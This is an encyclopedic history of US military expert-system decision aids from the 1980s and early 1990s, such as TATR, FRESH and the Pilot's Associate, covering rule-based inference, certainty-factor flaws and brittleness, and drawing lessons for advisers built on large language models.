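# Military decision aids of the expert-system era and their lessons for AI advisers in command

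## How a rule-based military adviser worked

A military decision aid is software that gives a commander or staff officer information, options or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. In the 1980s and 1990s the US armed forces built many such aids as expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules taken from human specialists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, paid for much of the work. Some of these programs went into use, but many did not. Hawkins and Kott, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe more than thirty years of attempts at intelligent support for command "with relatively little success". Armed forces are now testing advisers built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The builders of the older systems had already run into problems of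 evidence and trust, and they recorded them with unusual frankness.

### What a staff does

The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a field manual of May 1997, gives the commander alone total responsibility for the unit, though the commander may let staff officers decide matters within their own areas. Those officers work in sections such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. They gather reports, keep estimates up to date, make recommendations, write orders and check whether events follow the plan. Planning has seven steps: the staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, war-games each one, compares them, obtains the commander's approval and writes the orders. A course of action is a candidate plan for which forces do what, when and where. The steps are doctrine, the written principles and procedures by which a force expects to fight.

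Army divisions still plan this way. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes one cell that controls the current fight, another that prepares the next fight and a third that plans what comes after. The planning cell has nine authorised posts and the cell for the next fight has five, although some divisions have more than 580 authorised staff. A well-manned planning cell takes about two days to complete all seven steps. Trainers who watch division exercises often see staffs draft a course of action and hand it on for targeting without war-gaming it.

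Software can help assess the situation, for instance by merging reports and flagging unidentified aircraft. It can also draft courses of action, or compare drafts by estimating the losses, fuel and time each would involve. During execution, it can check incoming reports against the plan and raise an alert when they differ.

### Displaying, recommending and acting

Military decision aids also differ in how much authority the software has, and discussions of military automation often confuse three kinds of system. A display aid collects data and shows it. *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) describes one at the US Air Force's tactical air control center, where a retrieval system held some of the files on enemy targets and the rest were on paper, maps and photographs. A recommending aid proposes a conclusion or a plan, which has no effect until a person adopts it. A system that acts unless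 stopped carries out its own choice, and a person can only cancel it.

A recommendation has no effect if the operator is too busy to look at it, but an air-defence system that acts unless stopped will still fire.

Engineers have finer scales for this. The best-known one, in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, has ten levels. At the lowest level, a human does everything without a computer's help, and at the next, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. The paper also separates four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warship's designers could fully automate aircraft tracking and leave firing to a human. In practice, the functions overlap. A screen designed to display information also gives its viewers a conclusion when it draws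 an aircraft in the colour reserved for enemies.

### Inside an expert system

Expert systems grew out of civilian science. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) traces them from DENDRAL, a 1965 program for analysing chemical compounds, to MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. Stanford researchers began MYCIN in 1972 to diagnose and treat blood infections, while PROSPECTOR advised geologists on mineral deposits.

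A typical expert system had four parts. The facts described the case at hand. The rules held the specialists' knowledge in if-then form. The inference engine was general-purpose code that matched rules against facts. When a rule's conditions held, the engine added the rule's conclusion to the facts, where it could satisfy another rule. The explanation trace logged which rules fired and on what facts, so a user who doubted a conclusion could retrace the reasoning.

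The engine contains no medical or military knowledge, so vendors could sell it without rules, as an "expert-system shell", and let buyers add their own. The approach spread well beyond the laboratory. *Guide for the Management of Expert Systems Development* (Kameny, Khan and colleagues, 1989), a RAND study for the Pentagon, catalogued 32 applications, mostly in logistics, including an airlift allocator and an inventory manager's assistant.

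The Tactical Air Target Recommender (TATR) was a rule-based prototype that RAND built for DARPA to help Air Force officers choose which enemy airfields to attack the next day and what to hit on them. The database usually described each airfield in 80 or more plain statements, such as that the cloud ceiling was 4,500 feet or that the airfield had 75 double-bay shelters. The rules read almost like English. One of them rated parked aircraft as a target by the share standing in the open. The rating was excellent above 25 per cent, very good above 20 and good above 15. At 15 per cent or below, the program did not recommend them as a target.

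After rating everything on an airfield, TATR worked out which weapons would be effective, estimated how many sorties (flights by single aircraft) the enemy would lose and ranked the airfields by that number. In one sample list, an attack on the top airfield cut its capacity from 640 sorties a day to 238, while an attack on another cut it only from 288 to 270. The officer could then remove an airfield from the list, try a different aircraft or project the campaign several days ahead, and the program would replan. The officer could also change some settings, such as the desired level of damage. Limits from higher command were kept in a separate policy file that officers had no authority to alter. One rule in that file barred the use of a type of F-16 against airfields more than 400 nautical miles from the battle area.

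When no damage report came in, TATR assumed by default that the planned strike had flown and had done the expected damage. A planner needs some such assumption to keep working, but after a few missing reports the database could no longer match the real airfield.

The rules came from knowledge engineering, the practice of interviewing specialists and turning what they say into rules a program can use. The RAND team held long discussions with experienced Air Force targeting officers, wrote down their rules of thumb, tightened the wording with them and coded the result. Selected officers then worked with the program, and the rules changed with use. The Army's communications-electronics command used a similar method for a program that planned corps operations. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a study project on that program, computer scientists drew the rules from a group of students at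 the Army War College.

Callero and colleagues acknowledged that a specialist's knowledge may be incomplete or inconsistent, and is often hard to put into words. They also noted that in peacetime the Air Force's expert targeteers were scattered, and that expertise in large-scale war against modern forces was generally lacking. They took this as a reason to build the aid, since it would collect scattered knowledge in one place before a war began. But the lack of expertise also limited the aid just as much, because interviews could recover only what officers believed about such a war, and few of them had fought one.

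### Three rules and an unknown aircraft

The following example is invented. An aircraft is 15 nautical miles from a warship and closing. It has not answered the ship's civil identification signal, and it is outside the published air routes. The ship's adviser has three rules:

- **Airliner rule:** if an aircraft gives no civil identification reply and is outside the published routes, then it is not a scheduled airliner.
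- **Threat rule:** if an aircraft is not a scheduled airliner and is closing on the ship, then it is a possible threat.
- **Warning rule:** if an aircraft is a possible threat and is within 20 nautical miles, then recommend a radio warning.

On the first pass the engine can fire only the airliner rule, because the other two need facts that are not yet in the database. The airliner rule adds "not a scheduled airliner" to the database. The threat rule's conditions are then met, so it fires on the second pass and adds "possible threat". On the third pass the warning rule fires and the recommendation appears on the screen. No rule can add anything new, so the engine stops. If the officer asks why, the program prints the chain in reverse, from the warning back to the missing reply and the position off the routes.

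If the aircraft is instead an airliner with a dead transponder, flying around a thunderstorm, every fact in the database is still true and every rule still fires, but the airliner rule's conclusion is false. The trace shows that this rule has no exception for diversions, but only an officer who already suspects a diversion will notice the omission. A knowledge engineer can add that exception the next day, but can't add exceptions for cases nobody has thought of. This failure is an example of brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when a case differs from those a system was built or trained for. Hawkins and Kott add that hand-written rules may reproduce the biases and narrow thinking of the people who supplied them.

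### Adding up uncertain evidence

The three invented rules conclude flatly, which specialists seldom do. MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that their medical experts used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore attached a number to most rules, the certainty factor (CF), which runs from −1 to 1 and records how far a piece of evidence should shift belief in a conclusion. Two positive factors, a and b, combine like this:

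CF = a + b(1 − a)

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a radar operator reports the unknown aircraft descending towards the ship, which supports "hostile" with a factor of 0.6. A second station also reports a descent, with a factor of 0.5. The combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first report left a gap of 0.4 between the score and certainty, and the second closed half of it. The order of the reports doesn't change the result.

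But if the second station has no radar and is repeating what it heard from the first, there is only one observation, worth 0.6, and the formula still returns 0.8. If the radar operator misread the altitude, the mistake counts twice. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates the fault with the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died should raise belief a good deal, and much less if they all turn out to come from one source, but the formula treats both cases the same.

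Heckerman also showed that the combining formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, if CF = (λ − 1)/λ for evidence in favour. Here λ is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Combining two reports then amounts to multiplying their ratios. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, and their product, 5, converts back to a factor of 0.8. The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent of each other, both among hostile aircraft and among non-hostile ones. A mere repetition adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1, the product stays at 2.5 and the factor should have stayed at 0.6.

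A certainty factor measures a change in belief, so an officer who reads 0.8 as "80 per cent likely" has misread it. If one such aircraft in ten is hostile, the odds before any report are 1 to 9. A factor of 0.8 multiplies those odds by 5, giving 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 per cent. Without the duplicate it is about 22 per cent. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, remark that even the research literature often overlooked the distinction between a change in belief and the belief itself.

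Separate sensors do not fully solve the problem, as Heckerman shows with his own example of an unidentified aircraft. The clues are airspeed, fuselage size and the shape of the heat plume. The formula requires these clues to be independent both among aircraft of a given type and among all other aircraft. They may well be independent within the given type, but they cannot be among the others, because that group mixes airliners, light aircraft and much else, so a low speed makes a small fuselage more likely.

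Heckerman and Horvitz argue that all this stems from a difference between certain and uncertain rules. A rule that proves its conclusion outright still holds when new facts are added, but an uncertain rule may need a different weight. In their example, an earthquake can also set off a burglar alarm, so the ringing is strong evidence of a burglar only until the radio reports a tremor. A rule-writer can cover this only by writing separate rules for the combinations of evidence, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of clues. They proposed belief networks, diagrams that record which facts depend on which, and these later became the usual tool for handling such dependencies.

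MYCIN's developers knew of several weaknesses. One was that many weak rules together raise the score towards certainty very fast. Ten rules worth 0.3 each, for example, produce a score of 0.97. This problem emerged when a colleague considered using the formula in HASP/SIAP, a military program for interpreting sonar signals. Another weakness was that a single opposing rule of 0.8 could lower a score of 0.999 to 0.199, which was low enough for MYCIN to ignore the hypothesis. The developers changed the arithmetic in about 1977, and after that the same rule left the score at about 0.99.

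They kept the formula because MYCIN's decisions were good. That defence has some force, but it depends on the kind of decision MYCIN made. The program produced a group of leading candidates, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that there would have been reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to find the single best diagnosis. A ship's crew trying to identify an unknown aircraft needs a single answer.

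Even a sound score can do harm, or no good, depending on how people use it. Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Psychologists tested it in experiments in the 1990s. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is correct. Hawkins and Kott expect veterans to be more willing than novices to overrule a machine's recommendation. In their view, veterans may still have more to gain from the advice, because habit draws them to a familiar solution when a better one exists.

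### Advice from a large language model

A large-model adviser is a decision aid built on a large language model. Its developers train a network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Given an officer's question and any supporting documents, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can bring different answers, which Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, also writing for the Modern War Institute, see as a problem for testing. Unlike a program such as TATR, a large model has no explicit list of rules that an officer could read, dispute or correct. It can supply reasons on request, but it generates them in the same way as the answer, and they may not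 reflect how it arrived at that answer. At an Army workshop on machine-made courses of action, one officer worried about recommending a plan to a commander without being able to explain why. A large model also covers more subjects than TATR, which had rules for airfields but nothing on its menus for an officer who wanted to attack a port. The model will answer almost any question, including one about the port, and will write just as fluently when little in its training bears on the case.

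## 1983–1990: Expert systems for fleet commanders

In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason about military problems. Officers at US Pacific Fleet headquarters used one of its products daily for advice on which ships were fit for which duties. Much of what follows comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

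### Selling the programme

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general technology. He expected better chips to lead to faster computers, faster computers to run better artificial intelligence, and military uses to follow that nobody could yet name. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to get the money from the Pentagon and Congress and doubted he could get it for general technology, so he wanted specific military products with deadlines.

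Kahn's draft of May 1983 described military applications as something the research might eventually make possible. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery in September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had joined the agency the month before, rewrite the draft with a small team. Their version of 28 October reversed the argument, so that the applications would set the requirements for the software, the software for the computers, and the computers for the chips. Kahn found the result inflammatory. He supplied the timetables that Cooper still wanted, on condition that the plan carried no author's name.

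The plan had one application for each service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic crew member called the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, and "battle management" for the Navy. The naval program was to estimate the strength of both sides' forces and state how uncertain the estimates were, then propose strikes, simulate them, write the operations plan and explain its reasoning. The planners thought this would take about 20,000 rules and a computer running ten billion instructions a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules, and conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

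The people building the applications were to start at once, on the assumption that the chips and computers they needed would arrive on schedule. Roland and Shiman point out that the plan depended on breakthroughs, which can't be scheduled.

Congress was more worried about Japan, whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" programme in artificial intelligence. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought its researchers were well behind. Cooper later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. One senior House staff member told him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

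To win over the armed services, Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon also commissioned a study from a panel of outside advisers. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) endorsed battle management as a problem that would advance the technology, and treated expert systems as the core of most military uses. But it also contrasted a laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to answer, with a life-or-death system, which would need 10,000 rules and have to answer in one second. The panel warned that collecting the rules from specialists might cost more than everything else combined, including the hardware.

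### The test bed at Pearl Harbor

The naval work consisted of one project ashore and one afloat. The one ashore served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and was to have five expert systems. The Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH) came first and had the most clerical job, which was to monitor the fleet's readiness and help assign ships to duties. The Capabilities Assessment Expert System (CASES) would compare American and hostile forces. A third system would simulate how different courses of action might turn out, a fourth would draft operations plans, and a fifth would help develop strategy for the whole theatre.

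The developers worked in a test bed, a room near the operational headquarters that received the same data as the headquarters. They isolated it so that nothing done there could affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried each version under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong with it. The computers arrived in 1985, and the test bed was complete by March 1986. FRESH was installed that June, and its developers demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy two months later.

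Sherwood (1988), a Navy supply officer who watched the program at work in Pearl Harbor, described how it was developed in a master's thesis, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*. Texas Instruments and BTG built the program, and a Texas Instruments knowledge engineer drew the rules from officers on the fleet staff. The developers first built software for a small part of the scheduling problem, such as whether one ship could replace another, put it into use, and then added more. They delivered new software every 45 to 90 days.

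### What FRESH took in and gave back

FRESH received some data as it came in, including the positions of American ships and intelligence reports on Soviet, Chinese and other forces. It received ships' status reports every six hours. Twice a week, staff loaded magnetic tapes listing each ship's weapons and its schedule for the quarter. A tape of installed equipment came every three to five months. Staff typed in movement reports and casualty reports, which described broken equipment. The program also held fuel prices and the Navy's limits on time away from home, under which a ship deployed for six months then spent twelve operating from its home port.

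FRESH's basic computation compared the combat-readiness ratings in each ship's status report with a threshold the staff had set for the ship's main mission. If a rating crossed the threshold, FRESH raised an alert. Every day it listed the ships rated C3 (marginally ready for combat) or C4 (not ready), and the staff used the list in their briefing.

If a ship could no longer do its job, FRESH ranked possible replacements by how well they could carry out the mission. It explained the ranking on request, listed the duties each substitute would miss, and estimated the time and fuel each would need to get there. Officers could also ask hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if a particular ship's radar failed, without altering the real data.

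In one of the Navy's practice scenarios, the cruiser USS *Worden* is about to leave Pearl Harbor for a passage through the Sea of Japan that requires a particular type of air-search radar, but the ship reports that this radar is out of action. An officer using the program might ask when the radar will be repaired, then which other cruisers in port carry the same type. The officer checks the schedules of two candidates, *Halsey* and *Fox*, and asks whether *Halsey*'s radar is working and how much fuel the ship has left. These questions are simple, but without the program the officer would have had to gather the answers from separate reports, schedules and people's memories.

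At the first demonstration, users asked questions through IRUS, a language program written largely by the research firm BBN. It recognised about 5,000 words, including proper names and naval terms. Sherwood also describes a simpler interface, a "natural language menu", which translated English-like commands into functions the program could run. A menu restricts what users can ask, but it also keeps them from asking many questions the program cannot understand.

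### Fifteen hours and ninety minutes

Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 an improved FRESH took ninety minutes to do tasks that usually took the fleet staff fifteen hours. They do not say what the tasks were or who timed them. The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, repeats the figure for "certain planning tasks" in a favourable account of the programme, and gives it extra weight because the system was running on the headquarters' real data.

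Sherwood saw FRESH take minutes to update casualty reports and support the decisions that followed, which had taken several hours by hand. At the Atlantic Fleet, which had no such program, several people could spend a full working day or longer finding a replacement for a disabled ship. Sherwood's account is the best clue to what the fifteen-hour task was, and it suggests ship replacement as the most likely candidate, though this is an inference.

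A tenfold saving in time does not show whether the staff then sent the right ship. Testing that would have required giving the same problems to officers with and without FRESH and having others judge their choices. Sherwood's thesis, which was not meant to prove the program's effectiveness, describes no such trial. Sherwood writes that, according to preliminary results, FRESH had matched the staff in quality as well as speed, but then gives evidence only about time.

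Users also had good reason to check FRESH's answers, because the database contained duplicates, errors and empty fields. The developers had recorded the equipment installed on the first ship of each class and assumed that its sister ships had the same. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, the later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. In a case like *Worden*'s, FRESH could therefore quickly recommend a ship that lacked the equipment the mission required.

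The daily alerts gave a ship's poor rating without the cause. A C4 might mean a major breakdown or only a lack of training, and the staff had to query FRESH further to find out which. FRESH was also supposed to produce schedules five years ahead. It built them from quarterly schedules that officers still made by hand, a job that could take weeks or months. It also planned each battle group around its largest ship. A destroyer does not need maintenance at the same times as an aircraft carrier, so the later years of the destroyer's schedule were of little use.

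Roland and Shiman write that by 1987 the Navy was using FRESH routinely to monitor its Pacific ships. Sherwood, writing in March 1988, calls its real-time operational use "very limited". Both can be right if the Navy used the daily alert list routinely but was still testing most of the rest of the system.

Speed did have one benefit that could help the quality of decisions, because it made hypothetical questions easier to examine. The Atlantic Fleet's schedulers told Sherwood that these questions took so much work that they rarely asked any. If a ship reported a minor fault that might get worse, they were likely to wait until the ship could no longer do its job before looking for a substitute, while their counterparts at Pearl Harbor could look for one beforehand.

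### Advice aboard a carrier

The shipboard project put the Combat Action Team, an expert system, on the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had been developing shipboard software for the Navy since the 1970s, and they proposed to continue under Strategic Computing. The new system was to assess threats to the carrier and its escorts and recommend countermeasures. One component would alert the crew to possible threats. Another would ask expert users questions and turn their answers into new rules, so that the crew would depend less on visiting knowledge engineers.

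The system went aboard for testing in early 1986. Exercises in May convinced the Navy that it was useful, and an improved version sailed with the ship in August for six months in the western Pacific. It still could not run in real time. An hour's delay is acceptable in a scheduling aid but would make advice about an approaching aircraft useless.

The builders' second difficulty was that much of the knowledge the system needed was classified. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearances and did not want them, so they had to guess what kind of information the ship would use and develop the program with invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, whose staff adjusted it and added to its knowledge. The centre removed everything classified before sending the system back to Pittsburgh, so the researchers could not see the real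 information their program had used.

The Navy tried to make up for this by sending its own people to Pittsburgh for long stays. The Good Science Project considers the arrangement a minor drawback given how capable the researchers were. Roland and Shiman call it "hardly an ideal method" for building a working expert system, and the way such systems are corrected supports their criticism. People usually discover that a rule is missing an exception by examining a wrong conclusion together with the facts behind it, but the people at Carnegie Mellon who were best able to repair the program could not see those facts.

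### Why the Pacific Fleet took it up

At Pearl Harbor, the Navy decided what the expert systems should do, so DARPA did not have to guess. The officers who would use FRESH had supplied its rules, and when they complained about a version, they got a new one within about three months. They also never had to decide whether to install an unproven product, as users usually do. The Good Science Project observes that the system was already installed and running on their data when they had to judge it.

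Army leaders, by contrast, saw no pressing need for the driverless vehicle and put no money into its early development. The Defense Science Board had advised DARPA to develop applications whose future users were actively involved. It had also asked whether the services' short tours of duty might interrupt such work, since an officer who has learned to use and improve a new system soon leaves for another post.

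FRESH was fitted closely to one headquarters, and Sherwood's thesis asked what the Atlantic Fleet would need to change before adopting it. The inputs needed no changes because the whole Navy used the same reports. The Atlantic staff wanted the program to include the ships of NATO allies, show the Mediterranean in more detail and send revised schedules to ships automatically. Sherwood estimated that the work would take at least nine months, or 27 person-months. He compared offering FRESH to the fleet to giving a tractor to a farmer who had always ploughed with a horse. Adoption still depended on money from Congress.

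User involvement was probably only part of the explanation. FRESH dealt mainly with the Navy's own ships, for which the Navy had records and firm rules. If it made a wrong suggestion, an officer usually had time to reject it. The planned systems for campaigns and strategy would have had to reason about an enemy, and working closely with the staff could not have produced reliable facts about what that enemy would do.

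### The critics and the replies

The best-organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, criticised Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, and that artificial intelligence does not remove this limit. Because such situations arise constantly in war, they opposed letting computers make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. They attributed DARPA's confidence to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the exaggeration common in research proposals (quoted in Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*).

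The group most feared the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Computers would have to run it, perhaps with too little time for a president to decide anything. When two senators pressed Cooper on this at a hearing, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. One of them, Joseph Biden, replied that he did not want the programme in the hands of "a man like you".

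David Parnas, a software engineer, made the most technical case against the shield. In 1985 he resigned from a government panel on its battle-management computing and published his reasons. He argued that large programs become dependable because people use them, find the errors and repair them. Nobody could do that with the shield's software, since the only realistic test was a nuclear attack. Its programmers would have to guess at the enemy's weapons and decoys, and the war would be over before they could correct a wrong guess. The rest of the panel replied that a system made of loosely connected parts would be easier to test and could survive the failure of some of them. That design would limit the damage from a faulty part, but nobody could realistically test how the parts behaved together under attack.

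Cooper himself thought the missile shield would not work in his lifetime. According to Roland and Shiman, he and his superior moved DARPA's missile-defence research into a separate office, and criticism of Strategic Computing gradually died down. But the move addressed only the charge that Strategic Computing was a front for the shield. The more general objection about unforeseen situations also applied to advisory programs.

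Testing was also a problem for FRESH, though a less serious one. Ships' radars break down in peacetime, so the fleet staff could compare the program's advice with real cases week after week, which was never possible with a missile shield. Even so, company representatives told Sherwood that fully testing a single module was extremely difficult, if not impossible, because users could ask it a practically unlimited number of questions. When an answer was wrong, they often could not tell whether the program or the database was at fault, which almost doubled the time needed to find a solution. FRESH was also meant to work in combat, and the test bed could not show how it would perform once ships were being sunk and reports were late or false.

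Two members of the Defense Science Board's task force had more practical objections. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended building on powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, thought the military needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than it needed computing power. The board printed the conflicting views in signed appendices, and the programme went ahead unchanged.

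The evidence from Pearl Harbor largely supports Everett. The worst faults Sherwood found were in the Navy's records of its own ships, and a faster computer would not have corrected them.

### The later systems and the Army's version

The other four systems for Pearl Harbor started late. Work on CASES began in August 1987, nearly a year behind schedule, and work on the remaining three did not begin until 1988. Money was short by then because Congress had cut DARPA's research funds in late 1985 and a law to balance the federal budget had brought further cuts. The battle-management projects did not receive the new parallel computers they had expected, which would run many processors at once.

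DARPA had meanwhile proposed something similar for the Army. AirLand Battle Management, named after the Army's doctrine for fighting in Europe, aimed to cut the time an army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. One expert system would help corps staffs plan the movement of their forces, a second would do the same for divisions, and a third would plan the corps' artillery fire. The Army was interested at once and agreed in 1985 to share the cost, and DARPA had chosen the contractors by autumn 1986. As at Pearl Harbor, soldiers tried each prototype as soon as it was ready, and the Army set up groups at its bases to collect expert knowledge. The 9th Infantry Division at Fort Lewis, in Washington state, was enthusiastic about one prototype called ANALYST. In autumn 1987, as part of the project, BBN demonstrated a successor to IRUS designed to handle vague and confusing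 questions. These trials did not show that a corps staff could prepare a battle plan in two hours.

Strategic Computing faded out. DARPA published no annual report on it after 1988. A plan for a second phase, drafted in 1989 but never released, placed machine intelligence under "software" instead of giving it its own level. The programme's name disappeared from DARPA's budget in 1993, after most of the effort had moved to high-performance computing. Salisbury judges that it promised too much and delivered too little, though its work on speech and language did pass into military and commercial use. Roland and Shiman report that expert systems made for one job kept improving, but that DARPA never got the general-purpose system meant to serve all its applications. Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist whose warnings about Japan had helped persuade Congress, later conceded that the first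 generation of expert systems had proved narrow, brittle and isolated.

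## 1986–1992: The Pilot's Associate and failure outside the written rules

The Pacific Fleet's FRESH program dealt mostly with the Navy's own ships, and its users usually had hours to check its advice. The Pilot's Associate, the Air Force's part of Strategic Computing, had to advise on an enemy's moves within seconds, while its user was busy flying a fighter. Contractors began building it in 1986, but it never entered service. Some of the trouble came from slow computers, which better hardware would have fixed. The rest came from relying on written rules, which cover only the situations their writers thought of. The program still applies those rules in every other situation.

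### Five expert systems in one cockpit

The 1983 plan described the Pilot's Associate vaguely, so DARPA paid Perceptronics, a research company, and other contractors to work out what it should contain. They settled on five cooperating expert systems. Mission planning would plan and revise the route. System status would monitor the aircraft for faults, and situation assessment would judge outside threats. Tactics would propose ways to attack or escape, and the pilot interface would decide what to display and take spoken commands. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, group them as two assessors, two planners and an interface. Captain Sheila Banks was the project's chief engineer and Major Carl Lizza its manager at the Air Force's Wright laboratory in Ohio.

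The Air Force wrote few detailed requirements. One of its scientists, whom Roland and Shiman quote, called the statement of work "an almost philosophical document". That gave the contractors freedom to explore, though it must have left testers with little to test against. Lockheed led a team of eight companies and universities working on air-to-air combat, with $13.2 million from DARPA. McDonnell Aircraft led three companies working on attacks against ground targets, with $8.8 million. Both firms paid half the cost because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter.

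According to the Good Science Project, the planners saw two main technical risks. The system would need a computer about ten times as powerful as those available but small enough for a cockpit, and it would have to recognise at least 50 spoken words over the cockpit noise. They thought expert systems were ready. Computing and speech recognition advanced roughly as they had hoped, but expert systems did not.

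### What the demonstrations showed

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator. The program found a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, a sixth of the necessary speed. Nobody regarded that as a setback, because much of the software was not yet on the fastest machines and the planners expected parallel computers by about 1990. The Air Force asked for a version that could fly within three years. At the next demonstration, in November 1989, the program used less perfect sensor data, and Lockheed had moved parts of it to faster languages and computers.

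McDonnell's team had a harder time. Lizza, Banks and their colleague M. A. Whelan describe its work in *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a conference held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group. In June 1988 each minute of simulated flight took two hours to compute, so the team could barely develop or test anything. Only one of the six planned parts of the mission ran on fully integrated software.

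The cause was that McDonnell's engineers had designed the program for a massively parallel computer that did not yet exist. They did so because studies had found that a rule-based system spends 70 to 90 per cent of its operations matching rules against facts, a job that many processors could share. They split the knowledge into very small rules with one action each, and used seven ordinary machines to imitate a single shared memory. After every tick of the flight simulation, each machine had to send its changes to the others and wait for theirs.

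The team rebuilt the system in five months, with larger rules, more conventional code and machines that no longer waited for one another. The target was to run ten times slower than real time, but the new version, shown in February 1989, ran in real time. In its test mission, an aircraft flew low across the front line, an unknown missile site appeared, and the program planned a way round it. The pilot then received a new target, attacked it and met another unknown site on the way out.

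Lizza and colleagues were careful not to overstate this, and called the program a "functional skeleton". The map of dangerous ground took several minutes to compute, so the team had prepared it before the flight. System status reported only on fuel. Tactics consisted of one decision, whether to avoid a missile site or evade it, which depended mainly on distance. The designers had also prepared for the surprises in the mission. A version completed for October 1990 updated the danger map in flight and covered more of the aircraft's systems, but its builders still thought it lacked the depth for a fully robust system.

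### Conflicting advice and the pilot's intentions

When Lockheed's engineers joined their expert systems together, the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice because each system had its own objective. For example, the mission planning system might recommend a gentle course that saved fuel while the tactics system recommended a hard turn that burned it. Each recommendation could be correct for its system's objective. To choose between them, the program had to take into account what the pilot was trying to do.

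The Pilot's Associate had to infer the pilot's intentions because it could not keep asking about them. Michael McCoy, a human-factors engineer at McDonnell, attributes this need mainly to limited time and high workload. Lockheed used a plan-and-goal graph, which has broad goals at the top, such as surviving or destroying the target. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, then the smaller goals each plan requires, and at the bottom the pilot's individual actions. When the pilot does something, the program searches upwards for a plan and a goal that would explain it. If the pilot turns hard and releases flares, the path leads to "defeat the missile" and then to "survive". The program can then hold back its advice on fuel and give all five expert systems the same goal.

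A single action may have several explanations. A descent could be the start of an attack or an attempt to hide from radar, and the program may need the next action to distinguish between them. A pilot's new tactic poses a worse problem because the graph contains only plans that its designers drew. Like a mistake, the tactic may have no path to any goal.

A French delegate at the NATO conference raised this point, asking, "What about pilot creativity?" The answer, which AGARD printed with the paper, was that the pilot is in charge and that a computer that has lost track should stay quiet until it has caught up. This is a good principle, but it requires the program to detect that it has lost track. The program can do so when an action has no explanation in the graph, but not when the action happens to fit the wrong explanation. In that case, instead of staying quiet, it supports a plan the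 pilot does not have.

McDonnell's later version had a similar limit. It stored each plan with its assumptions and called for a new plan when an assumption failed, but this worked only for assumptions somebody had listed.

### What faster computers could not fix

The Good Science Project reports that the system never learned to recognise certain manoeuvres or to predict accurately the geometry that would follow, meaning where the aircraft would be in relation to each other and which way they would point. Tactical advice depends on this geometry because it largely determines who can shoot. The pilot needs the advice before the enemy finishes a manoeuvre, but the opening of a turn may fit several different manoeuvres.

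In their 1991 assessment, Banks and Lizza wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology". In the passage the Good Science Project quotes, they say that too little research had been done on uncertainty reasoning, pilot modelling and development tools, and that techniques for verifying such systems were also lacking.

None of these was mainly a shortage of computing power. A sixfold gain in speed would have brought Lockheed's 1988 program up to real time, and McDonnell had removed most of its own delay by redesigning the software. Slow hardware did have indirect effects, because it allows fewer tests and gives engineers a reason to leave knowledge out. More computing power would probably also have helped with geometry by letting the program simulate more possible futures, but the program would still have needed a sound model of what the enemy might do. Roland and Shiman conclude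 that, for artificial intelligence generally, the far more powerful computers of the late 1980s did not solve the problem as many researchers had hoped.

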